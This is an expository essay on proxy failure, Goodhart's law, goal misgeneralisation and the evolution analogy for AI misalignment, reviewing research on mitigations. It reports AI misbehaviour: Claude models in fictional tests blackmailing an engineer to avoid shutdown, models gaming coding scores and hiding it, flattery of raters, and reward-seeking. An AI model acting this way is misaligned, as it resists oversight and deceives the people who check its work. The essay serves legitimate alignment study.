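In the **extremal** case, optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range where it tracked the goal. Height predicts basketball success across the ordinary range of heights, but someone who is extremely tall because of a growth disorder may struggle to run.

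In the **causal** case, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but the correlation breaks down when someone tries to raise the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example with a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. If informative answers are usually longer, the reward model may learn to favour length. Training on its scores would then produce longer answers that are no better.

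**Adversarial.** Agents with goals of their own manipulate the proxy, as the rat farmers did.

| Kind of break | Example | Would the link have broken if nobody had acted on the cue? | Does anything gain by producing the cue alone? | Variant of Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside change | Fish leave cold green water | Yes | No | None |
| The learner's own competence | An agent fells trees faster than they regrow | No | No | Closest to extremal |
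| Pressure on the proxy | Residents of Hanoi farm rats | No | Yes | Causal or adversarial, sometimes extremal |
| No break | A team picks players by height alone | The link stays as it was | No | Regressional |

The boundaries between the variants are not sharp. John and colleagues argue that causal and adversarial Goodhart work in the same way and differ only in who or what raises the proxy. They treat regressional and extremal Goodhart as errors of inference, in which the world stays the same but the optimiser moves to a part of the data where the proxy is a worse guide. The tree-felling agent doesn't fit neatly into that category because it changes the world by destroying the forest.

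*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which version applies depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is very large. If very large gaps are rare, a very high score is still a good sign for the goal, but if they are common, the score may mostly reflect a very large gap.

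*Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, the reply by Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) to 20 published commentaries on their Hanoi article, makes a distinction close to the one in the table. It calls a failure "closed" if the proxy gets worse because of the optimisation, and "open" if it fails for reasons outside that process. Their original definition covered only closed failures. They added the open kind because so many commentators had used the term for it.

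When an outside change makes a cue outdated, the failure is open, but open failures also include proxies that were never any good. Braganza and colleagues suggest that relying more heavily on a proxy may help when the failure is open, but tends to make a closed failure worse. Relying more heavily may help when a proxy is incomplete but still informative, but it does not help when a cue is outdated, because a penguin that followed cold green water more faithfully would find no more fish.

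The two ways of drawing the line also disagree about mimicry. Some poisonous animals have bright colours, which predators learn to avoid. Harmless species then evolve the same colours, making bright colour a less reliable sign of poison. Braganza and colleagues suggest that this is one party exploiting another's proxy, which they discuss as a kind of open failure. But if predators ignored the colour, natural selection would not favour copying it, so by the test in the table this is pressure on the proxy.

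Machine learning has a close equivalent to the mimicry case. A spam filter may learn that certain phrases indicate spam, and spammers will then stop using those phrases because the filter blocks them. If a one-time outside change had broken the link between phrases and spam, retraining on new data would repair it, but against spammers the repair lasts only until they respond to it.

### Correct feedback and flawed feedback

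Goodhart's law also gets confused with goal misgeneralisation because both can end with a capable system doing the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation the training feedback is correct, whereas in specification gaming it rewards behaviour that the designers don't want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes "reward hacking", a closely related term, as optimisation that exploits loopholes in the specified reward.

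A practical way to tell the two failures apart is to score the bad behaviour with the training reward. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, so the reward was fine and the agent misgeneralised. A language model that flatters its users may earn high ratings from them, in which case the ratings are at fault. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives flattery and deception in models trained on human ratings as examples of proxy failure. It also cites work from 2025 in which language models exploited flaws in the scoring of coding problems and concealed it.

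Researchers don't always use the terms this way. Mishra and colleagues put "reward hacking" in the title of their study of models that learned to choose option A, even though the study's rewards were correct.

Whether the feedback was correct doesn't depend on what broke the link between cue and goal. The penguins and the tree-felling agent both had correct feedback, since starving birds leave no descendants and an empty forest yields no reward. But an outside change broke the link for the penguins, while the agent broke its own. The spam filter's labels may all be correct too, even though spammers deliberately work against it.

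Feedback can also go from nearly correct to badly flawed without anyone changing the rules. The Hanoi bounty paid for roughly what the officials wanted as long as almost every tail came from a dead wild rat, but once residents started farming rats, it rewarded them for raising more. The distinction is therefore clearest for a system whose training has ended, because its feedback can no longer change. For a system that keeps learning, the answer may change over time.

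### Heuristics and control systems

A cue-to-action shortcut is in some ways more like a heuristic than a bounty, a comparison made in one of the commentaries on the Hanoi article. A heuristic replaces a hard question with an easy one. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and doctors can decide how to treat a suspected heart attack by asking at most three yes-or-no questions. Heuristics sometimes fail, for instance when heavy news coverage makes a rare event easy to remember, but they don't normally get worse because people use them. The commentary suggests this is because the parties involved want the same thing. A person's memory has no interests that conflict with making a good decision, and doctors and hospitals both want patients to survive, whereas the residents of Hanoi wanted a steady income.

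This is a good objection to treating every broken cue as proxy failure. In the news coverage case, the cue failed because of an outside change that the person's reliance on memory did not cause. But a cue can also fail through use when goals are shared. Nobody was working against the tree-felling agent, and its own actions still made its cue unreliable.

Braganza and colleagues reply that they are unsure whether heuristics belong in their framework. They want a proxy to be a single number, partly so they can use the mathematics of optimisation and partly because feedback can push a number ever higher. They accept the point about shared goals and agree that regulators should look for common ground with agents where it exists.

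Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, objects to the language of goals and agents, and proposes that proxy failure involves two systems that adjust to each other. One uses a signal about the other's state to control it. The controlled system changes in response, and the signal no longer indicates the same state. A signal that becomes inaccurate without this mutual adjustment doesn't count as proxy failure. By this standard, the penguins are not an example, because the sea doesn't adjust to where they swim.

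Pernu also argues that whether something counts as a failure depends on the observer's point of view. John and colleagues treat drug addiction as proxy failure, because drugs directly raise dopamine, a chemical signal that the brain uses as a proxy for value. Addiction is a disaster for the person, even though the dopamine system is working as it should. Pernu proposes judging both from the standpoint of a larger system that contains them.

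Braganza and colleagues welcome the idea of nested control systems but doubt that the larger system's goal is always the right standard. For example, a market may reward a company for getting its customers addicted, and the customers' goals should arguably matter more than the market's. They also point out that a control system's target state is effectively a goal.

Pernu is right that people have to choose a goal before they can call something a failure. Rat farming, for example, was a success for the farmers. But once people have chosen a goal, the cause of the broken link between the measure and that goal is a factual matter. Whether or not Hanoi was right to aim for fewer rats, the bounty made tails a worse measure of that aim.

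### When maximising a proxy does harm

Imperfect proxies are often useful, but maximising one can make things worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a simple model to work out when this happens. In the model, a person wants more of several features of the world, but resources are limited. A machine maximises a proxy that leaves out at least one of those features.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each and rise together, that the site uses all its resources, and that no feature can fall below zero:

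| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the true value rises with the proxy. After the proxy passes 10, the true value falls, slowly and then fast. It drops by almost 1.9 points while the proxy gains its last 0.14. Nothing outside the site has changed, so the optimisation causes all of the harm.

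Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles at a final state, every feature that the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. If any such feature were above its minimum, the machine could still score higher by reducing it a little and shifting the resources to a feature in the proxy.

This doesn't yet prove that the final state is bad, since the neglected features might not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the condition that, roughly, no gain possible with the available resources can make up for unlimited losses in another feature. If this holds, and a neglected feature can fall far enough, maximising the proxy eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level.

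Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because real losses may have a floor. Suppose that someone values happiness x and beauty y equally, that neither can be negative, and that the available resources require

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The proxy is happiness alone. Maximising it gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. If the starting point is (3, 3), the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it is (2, 2), the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so maximising the proxy helps even though the condition holds.

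The condition is too strong because it excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Rescaling the total value in the example to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't change the best and worst outcomes or the damage, but the condition no longer holds.

Neth offers two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every best possible state, at least one neglected feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to the best outcome, but it may still improve on the present.
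- **Actual Balance:** some neglected feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state where it is at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then ends in a worse state than the one it started from.

Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, because the best state has x and y at about 3.32 each. Only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance. Harm therefore depends partly on how good the starting state is. A proxy is most dangerous when it replaces an arrangement that was maintaining the neglected features fairly well.

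These results describe only where the optimisation ends, not how soon the damage begins. They also come from a model in which the optimiser causes every change. Neth points out that in the real world, a natural disaster can lower the true value while the proxy is still helping, and unrelated events can push the world out of the range in which the proxy works. Someone who sees results getting worse may be unable to tell whether the optimisation, an outside change or both broke the link between the proxy and the true value.

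## Does human evolution show what will happen to trained AI systems?

Humans still have drives that natural selection favoured in a world without sugar refineries or contraceptives. Writers on AI risk often use this to argue that a trained system's drives may part from its training objective. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection favoured drives that went along with survival and reproduction, such as a taste for sugar and a desire for sex.
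2. Culture and technology then changed the human environment far faster than genes could follow.
3. The drives persisted, although acting on them no longer had the same effect on reproduction.
4. Training shapes an AI system by its results, much as selection shaped humans, so the system's drives may also persist after its world changes and they stop serving the objective.

### Old drives in a new environment

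Newborns like sweet tastes and reject bitter ones without being taught. When sugar was scarce, eating as much of it as possible was a good rule. Many industrialised societies now produce more refined sugar than people could eat, and the anthropology magazine Sapiens describes a destructive mismatch between the drive to eat sugar, the supply and the body's response.

An evolutionary mismatch is a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effect it was selected for. The term is broader than "evolutionary trap", since a mismatch can be harmless. If cats disappear from an area, the mice there can no longer use their ability to escape from cats, but they are better off.

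Either the cue or the response to it can be wrong. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, so its sweetness is a misleading cue. Sugar does provide energy, but eating as much of it as possible is no longer a good response.

Some mismatches involve learning. Children usually develop a sexual aversion to the people they grow up with, which used to be a reliable way to avoid mating with siblings. People who grew up in adoptive families are typically averse to sex with their adoptive relatives. Siblings who grew up apart sometimes feel strongly attracted to each other when they meet as adults, and knowing they are related doesn't seem to replace the missing cue.

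Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made the best-known version of the argument about AI. In an essay on Read the Sequences, he points out that the brain makes sex pleasurable whether or not it can produce a child. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that human behaviour still tracked reproductive success when farming began and diverged from it later, when contraception and other technology arrived in one burst that was very fast compared with natural selection.

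The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, less than three human generations ago, so natural selection has had almost no time to change an inherited drive.

Yudkowsky concludes that training a system hard on an exact objective doesn't make it pursue that objective in new environments. Training corrects wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but a wrong goal that agrees with the objective in every training case produces no errors to correct. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its goals do, as happened with the CoinRun agent, which dodged enemies but ran past the coin.

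### The billion-fold gap

Pope (2023) objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human case depended on two learners working at very different speeds. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but the methods that kept its goals aligned stop working.

Natural selection changes a species slightly in each generation, while each brain learns throughout its life. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the number of updates per generation is

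2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

In most species, nearly all of this learning disappears when the animal dies. Humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, each generation inherits the equivalent of about 126,000 brain updates, so Pope estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

Ordinary AI training has no such gap, because gradient descent adjusts the finished system's weights directly. Pope says that to recreate the human case, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Pope considers this a bad idea even for a developer who cares only about capability. One method with an inner and an outer loop used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop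 than in the outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

Pope also disputes that humans are an example of a system trained in one environment and used in another. Each person's brain starts learning afresh, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two training runs of the same design on different data. This is a good objection for learned tastes, since nobody is born wanting ice cream. It is weaker for the liking for sweetness, which babies have before they have learned much and which has changed little since ancestral times.

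Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that the two processes differ, but they draw a less hopeful conclusion. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that natural selection had to fit the instructions for building a human into about 750 megabytes of DNA, at a rate of a few bits per generation. Gradient descent calculates an adjustment to every one of a model's billions of weights for each batch of text.

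Yudkowsky and Soares think humans became friendly partly because genes can carry only limited information. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes for real friendliness were a simpler way to achieve this than genes for faking it in every situation. Gradient descent can train a vast number of separate conversational patterns into a model, so it could produce friendly behaviour without friendliness. A model can also understand a value without holding it, just as it can predict what drunk people say without being drunk.

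Both sides may be right about the wider channel. It makes gradient descent better at correcting faults that appear in training, but it doesn't help with a goal that matches the objective throughout training. The earlier experiments on simple and salient cues are better evidence than the size of the human genome about which goals training favours in that situation.

### Was fitness ever the target?

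Another critic, Kaj Sotala, objects to the argument's premise that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness. In Sotala's view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the goal of selection.

Sotala illustrates this with a breeder who wants pale moths. The breeder starts with 36 moths that have two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 48 that have one copy of it and one of a dark variant, and 16 that have two dark copies. All of the first group get to breed, along with three quarters of the second and half of the third. Suppose each of these moths contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation:

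| Variant | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness (after / before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 120 | 36 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 5,400 | 45 |
| Dark | 80 | 36 × 50 + 8 × 100 = 2,600 | 32.5 |

The breeder selected for paleness, and the fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was. In nature, the traits that selection favours also keep changing. Dark peppered moths spread in England when factory soot blackened their surroundings, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. A developer, by contrast, can train an AI on the same objective throughout.

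Sotala also doubts that humans have abandoned what selection favoured. People want sex, but they also want children and care for them, and in one 2022 study only 22% of participants neither had children nor wanted any. People also limited family size long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. On this view, people have always weighed children against other desires and still do. Sotala takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained only to care about human values would keep doing so as it became more capable.

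The argument can survive most of these points, because it requires only that drives persist while their consequences change, not that the target is fixed. A go program that trains against copies of itself may win with a crude tactic until its opponents learn to defend against it, but its objective is still to win. Similarly, dark moths spread because birds found them harder to see on dark trees, so the change in colour was a result of survival and wasn't arbitrary.

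Sotala accepts this weaker version of the argument but disputes the stronger claim that the human case shows an AI's behaviour would, by default, depart unrecognisably from its intended goal. Sotala replies that people mostly still do what they always did, in somewhat different forms and proportions.

But old drives can also produce new behaviour. For most of history, nobody could have tried to eradicate a disease. Then people learned to mass-produce vaccines, set up international organisations and eradicated smallpox. Curiosity, altruism and fear of death had existed all along, but they now led to actions that no one could have predicted from earlier behaviour. A drive towards a result can change behaviour more than a drive to perform a particular action, because a capable agent will look for new ways to get the result.

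It is also unclear how badly humans are doing by evolution's standard. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares argues that people don't weigh their choices by how many descendants they will have. Soares also gives a reasonable counterargument, that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, because selection would already have produced it. A more recent essay, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, suggests that a stronger drive to reproduce might have reduced the human population by leaving people less time for the work that led to industrial civilisation. This is hard to test. Humans are very numerous, but most have far fewer children than they could, so the answer depends on which of these one measures.

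### Other analogies

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, keeps the comparison with humans but matches the parts differently.

| In humans | Usual analogy | Byrnes's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Researchers choosing designs and reward functions |
| Learning during a lifetime | No clear counterpart | Training |
| An adult's values | The trained system's drives | The trained system's drives |

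This changes the lesson of the sugar example. In Byrnes's version, natural selection gave the brain a reward for sweetness, and people learn to like ice cream because it triggers that reward. The feedback is flawed because it rewards people for eating sugar that harms them, so the example is closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralisation. If natural selection is the trainer, the feedback is correct, because people whose drives reduce their reproduction leave fewer descendants, but it is very slow.

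In Byrnes's version, researchers may still choose a reward that doesn't match what they want, and the system may still learn values that don't match the reward. Humans show the second mismatch too, since many people refuse addictive drugs that would be intensely rewarding.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* supports part of Byrnes's comparison by arguing that evolution produces genomes, whereas AI training produces the equivalent of individual brains. A genome of reasonable size probably couldn't guarantee that an adult would pursue one abstract goal in every environment. Evolution's failure to produce such a genome suggests that developers couldn't determine an AI's goals just by choosing its design and training settings, but developers don't rely on those choices alone.

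Selective breeding is another alternative to the evolution analogy, since breeders, like AI developers, choose both the environment and the behaviour they reward. Many dog breeds are reliably friendly to people, which is more encouraging than the sugar example. But breeders have only tested this friendliness in animals as intelligent as dogs. A far more intelligent dog might love being looked after but prefer a better owner to the humans it has.

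### Which learner is slow and which is fast?

Whether a drive becomes outdated depends on how many useful corrections a learner receives while its environment changes. Natural selection has had fewer than three generations to respond to the contraceptive pill. A developer who retrains a model for 1,000 steps corrects it 1,000 times, possibly within a day. Training can therefore correct an outdated drive much faster than natural selection can, provided that the new training includes situations where the drive fails and the feedback penalises it.

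A learned cue can stop tracking its goal without Pope's billion-fold gap. The CoinRun agent kept running to the right because its training had ended before the researchers moved the coin. The gap matters more for explaining how humans could change their own environment before natural selection responded. An AI system would be closer to the human case if fast learning changed its abilities or surroundings while its underlying drives stayed the same.

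| Case | Slow learner | Fast learner | Fast steps per slow step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Natural selection | The brain | About 1.26 billion |
| Training a model to predict text | Gradient descent | None that lasts between updates | Not applicable |
| Training an agent on long tasks | Gradient descent | The agent's memory during a task | 100,000, if a task takes 100,000 steps |
| Released agents that share notes | The developer's retraining | Memory and shared notes | No limit until retraining |

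In the 2023 discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Charlie Steiner suggests that evolution may be the better analogy if future systems do a lot of meta-learning, where training produces a system that itself learns. The agent that followed a bot is a small example. Gradient descent slowly taught it to follow, and it then used its memory to quickly learn each route, right or wrong. This took far fewer than a billion fast steps for each slow one.

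A long task alone doesn't recreate the human gap, because what the agent learns is lost when the task ends. The book's online resources compare the language models of 2024 to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their past but can't form new memories. If agents write notes that later agents read, the notes can serve the same function as culture.

As a rough calculation, suppose an agent takes 100,000 steps between weight updates and its notes preserve one part in 10,000 of what it learns, the same share that Pope assumed for humans. The notes then carry 10 steps' worth of learning per update, compared with 126,000 per generation for human culture. A weight update also contains far more information than a generation of natural selection, so during training, weight updates should easily keep pace with the learning that accumulates in the notes.

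After release, the weights stop changing but the notes can keep accumulating, and the total can eventually become large even if each agent adds little. The agents could then gain new abilities and change their surroundings while the drives in their weights stayed the same. This is the closest parallel to human culture, but it isn't exact. Developers can read the notes, delete them or retrain the model, whereas natural selection could not inspect or interrupt what people learned. The calculation also wrongly treats all learning steps as equally useful.

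Pope accepts that AI could still advance very quickly if AI systems contributed to AI research or sought out their own training data. Pope considers the second route riskier because training on self-selected data could gradually move a system away from human values, but expects most current alignment methods to keep working through such advances with ordinary engineering. Pope bases this forecast on how well the methods have held up through improvements made by human researchers, who work more slowly than AI systems might.

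### Better evidence than an analogy

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, but researchers can now test trained systems directly. It compares the evolution argument to estimating the casualties of a war already under way from the average for all wars. The average may help before a war starts, but it is of little use once there are reports from the war itself. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a related criticism, that the 2025 book barely justifies its central claim that AI systems will be seriously misaligned however developers train them.

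*AGI Ruin* anticipated some of this criticism. Yudkowsky argued that human evolution deserved special weight because it was the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing general intelligence. That argument has weakened since 2022, because language models now do a wide range of intellectual work and researchers can study how the models' goals carry over to new situations.

Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that an optimisation process can produce agents with goals other than the one it selects for, as evolution did. The human case also shows that such agents can change their environment faster than the process can correct them. But it can't show how likely this is for a trained AI, or how far its behaviour would depart from what its developers intended. Nobody can rerun human evolution in a different environment to find out what would have prevented the mismatch,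 whereas Langosco and colleagues could run that kind of test in CoinRun by moving the coin in some of the training levels.

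## What prevents or catches the failure?

Langosco and colleagues largely fixed the CoinRun agent by moving the coin in just 2% of its training levels. Those levels are separating cases, in which following the cue and pursuing the goal require different actions. An agent that ran past the coin earned no reward there, so training could correct the error. Other separating cases include a photograph of a cow on a beach, where there is no grass to serve as a cue, and a quiz with shuffled answers, where the correct option is not always A.

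Cases that separate the cue from the goal help only if training gives them enough weight, and developers can't foresee every case they will need. Developers therefore also need ways to notice, after release, that a cue no longer tracks the goal.

### Why ordinary training underuses rare cases

Ordinary training maximises the average score. When separating cases are rare, an agent that always follows the cue loses little, and a small improvement elsewhere can outweigh that loss. If separating cases make up 0.1% of the data and the best score in each is 1, an agent that fails all of them but scores 0.002 higher in every ordinary case has a higher average than an agent that succeeds in all of them without that gain.

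After release, the share of cases that separate the cue from the goal may change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent with a low enough training loss to be accepted as nearly perfect can then lose more than βC, where β is the new share of these cases and following the cue can lose more than C in each one. If β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, an agent that lost 0.001 in training can lose more than 0.72 after release.

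### Looking for the cases that hurt

Minimax expected regret training gives rare cases more weight by searching for situations where the agent's regret is high. Regret is the best achievable score in a situation minus the agent's score. The method lowers the largest regret that an adversary could cause by choosing the situations, rather than raising the average score over a fixed mix of them.

Suppose that the cheese is in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000:

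| Agent | Score, cheese in corner | Score, cheese elsewhere | Average loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Looks for the cheese, a little slowly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Ordinary training favours the agent that runs to the corner, and minimax regret training favours the one that looks for the cheese.

The adversary selects mazes with high regret instead of low scores because some mazes are impossible to solve. If a wall surrounds the cheese, every agent scores zero and learns nothing from the maze. Regret in that maze is also zero, so a search for high regret would not select it.

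Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the method works if training comes close enough to its objective. In the simplest setting, the agent sees the whole maze, so a single policy could be optimal in every maze and have no regret. An agent within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε in every maze, however often each kind of maze comes up after release. The guarantee covers only mazes that the adversary could have chosen.

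Real training can only approximate this adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations against domain randomisation, the standard method, which draws new mazes from a fixed mix. Prioritised level replay stores the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them again. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored mazes.

Both methods need an estimate of the best achievable score. One version used the highest score the agent had achieved in that maze. The other calculated it exactly with a maze-solving algorithm, which represents a better estimator than developers usually have.

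The researchers used three sets of mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. The third had keys and chests, and the chests usually outnumbered the keys. Mazes that separated the cue from the goal made up between one in 100,000 and one in ten of the training mazes, but almost all of the test mazes.

Domain randomisation needed about 10% of the mazes to be separating in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded with 1% separating mazes. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was separating.

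The approximations couldn't give more weight to cases that never came up. They failed when the original mix contained no separating mazes, because the researchers had deliberately limited ACCEL's edits to ones that could not create any. A variant whose edits could create such mazes succeeded even then.

The other weakness was in estimating regret. In the key task, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated regret from past scores. The separating mazes had few chests, so the agent rarely reached a high score by chance. The highest score on record was therefore too low, and ACCEL underestimated the regret and chose the wrong mazes to train on. This weakness matters outside mazes because nobody can calculate the best achievable score for most of the work people give to language models.

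The method also requires the reward to be correct in cases where the cue and the goal separate. If the designers never considered what should happen when the cheese is outside the corner, the reward may be wrong in the cases the adversary picks most often.

### Finding a second interpretation

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt, in *CoinRun*, to manage without rewards in cases where the cue and the goal separate. Their method, concept extrapolation, looks for different goals that fit the old rewards equally well and then uses new situations to tell them apart.

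One agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and recorded images of the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm compared these images with those from the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, which roughly matched "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin".

From there the agent could follow one of two courses. A "prudent" version maximised the average of both candidates. In the other version, a person looked at one typical picture for each candidate and chose between them, which gave the agent a single bit of information. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the chosen reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

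| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Prudent, no human choice | 65.42% |
| One human choice | 71.70% |

The human choice added about six percentage points. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, so the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong. The algorithm is also proprietary, and the test covers one game in which two candidates were enough. A language model's training data could fit thousands of different goals, and a person could not compare them all by looking at pictures.

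### Many requirements at once

A developer can also make a single cue less useful by training on many different measures of the goal. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose describing what people want through a large family of specific requirements. Each requirement consists of a loss (a measure of error), a set of situations, and a threshold for how much loss is acceptable. The aim is to minimise the probability that the system violates a requirement drawn at random from the family:

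P(average loss > threshold)

Their main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Suppose that model A predicts ordinary driving slightly better than model B, with a loss that is lower by 0.001. In rare hazards, which make up 0.1% of the data, A's loss is higher by 0.5. A still has the lower average, because

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0005

If there is a separate requirement for hazards, A fails it, and high accuracy on empty roads can't make up for that. A model gets no extra credit for exceeding a requirement.

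To train such a system, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give every requirement a weight and train a model on the weighted mix. They then raise the weights of the requirements the model meets least well, and repeat. The finished system picks one of the resulting models at random for each task. Like minimax regret training, the reweighting shifts training toward wherever the learner is failing.

They prove that the system will meet every training requirement on average, provided that some single model could meet them all with room to spare and that each round of training finds a nearly optimal model. The number of rounds that the theorem asks for is

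32 × log((n + 1)/δ) / ρ²

where n is the number of requirements, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and ρ is how far each round can beat the thresholds on weighted average. With 100 requirements, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, this comes to about 24,000 rounds, each of which trains a model. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the guarantee is far too expensive for a large model.

The theorem also covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a learner must train on before it also succeeds on new ones. Adding more requirements would not help if they all rewarded the same cue.

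In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, a commentary on the Hanoi article, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue that the brain limits the damage from any one proxy by having many. Separate circuits in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, drive eating, drinking and mating. People also keep acquiring new goals and replace those they can't achieve. Each goal is a rough proxy for evolutionary fitness, and pursuing many goals tracks fitness better than pursuing any one to the limit. On this account, addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on one goal.

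Sexual reproduction is a closer parallel to training on cases that separate the cue from the goal. It shuffles genes in every generation, so a gene doesn't always occur with the same partners. Natural selection therefore favours genes that work well in many combinations. In the same way, training data that shuffle animals and backgrounds favour image classifiers that work across many combinations of the two.

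Kurth-Nelson and colleagues support the argument with examples rather than a test, and some cases count against it. People have many drives, but they still eat too much sugar. A penguin that also needs to rest, avoid predators and find a mate will still look for fish in the wrong water. Having several goals doesn't help if the learner has only one cue for the goal that matters at that moment.

### Training on reasons

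The best evidence on current language models comes from tests of how far good behaviour carries over from training to unfamiliar situations. In 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude models as agents in fictional scenarios, and some models misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of training to prevent such behaviour.

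The first experiments used training scenarios much like the test. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave reduced the average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

They then tried examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These examples were far less like the test, because the assistant had no tools and no temptation of its own. But they worked as well as the best test-like examples, with about 1/28 as much data.

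The difference was clearest in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Test-like training can therefore leave developers worse informed, because the test no longer reveals a problem that still exists elsewhere.

The result depended on the last step of preparing the data as well as on the advice format. In that step, a model rewrote each answer to agree more closely with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without it, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The quality of the reasons apparently mattered at least as much as the choice of situation.

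Other additions to the training data helped too:

- Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.
- Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations gave a small further improvement, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

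The result with tools resembles the result of moving the coin. Most of the earlier safety training was in plain chat, so a model could have learned to behave well in chat without learning to behave well as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues attributed the original failure mainly to such gaps in training, rather than to a cue that had stopped tracking its goal. Their results are still relevant to outdated cues because they show that a correction can apply only to cases like its training examples or much more broadly.

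The experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models and mostly Anthropic's own tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, so it is hard to predict when those methods will stop working.

### A cue that works everywhere

Varied training environments make narrow cues less useful, but what the grader rewards remains a useful cue in all of them. In reinforcement learning, the grader is the program or model that scores the answers. A model that works out what its grader scores highly, and does that, can earn a high reward on any task. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking.

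*Physics of RL* hypothesises that varied training might favour reward-seeking over shortcuts that work on only one kind of task. Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 training steps and divides them equally among 100 kinds of task. A shortcut that works on one kind gets 100 steps of reinforcement, while reward-seeking can get all 10,000. With only one kind of task, both would get the same amount. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough.

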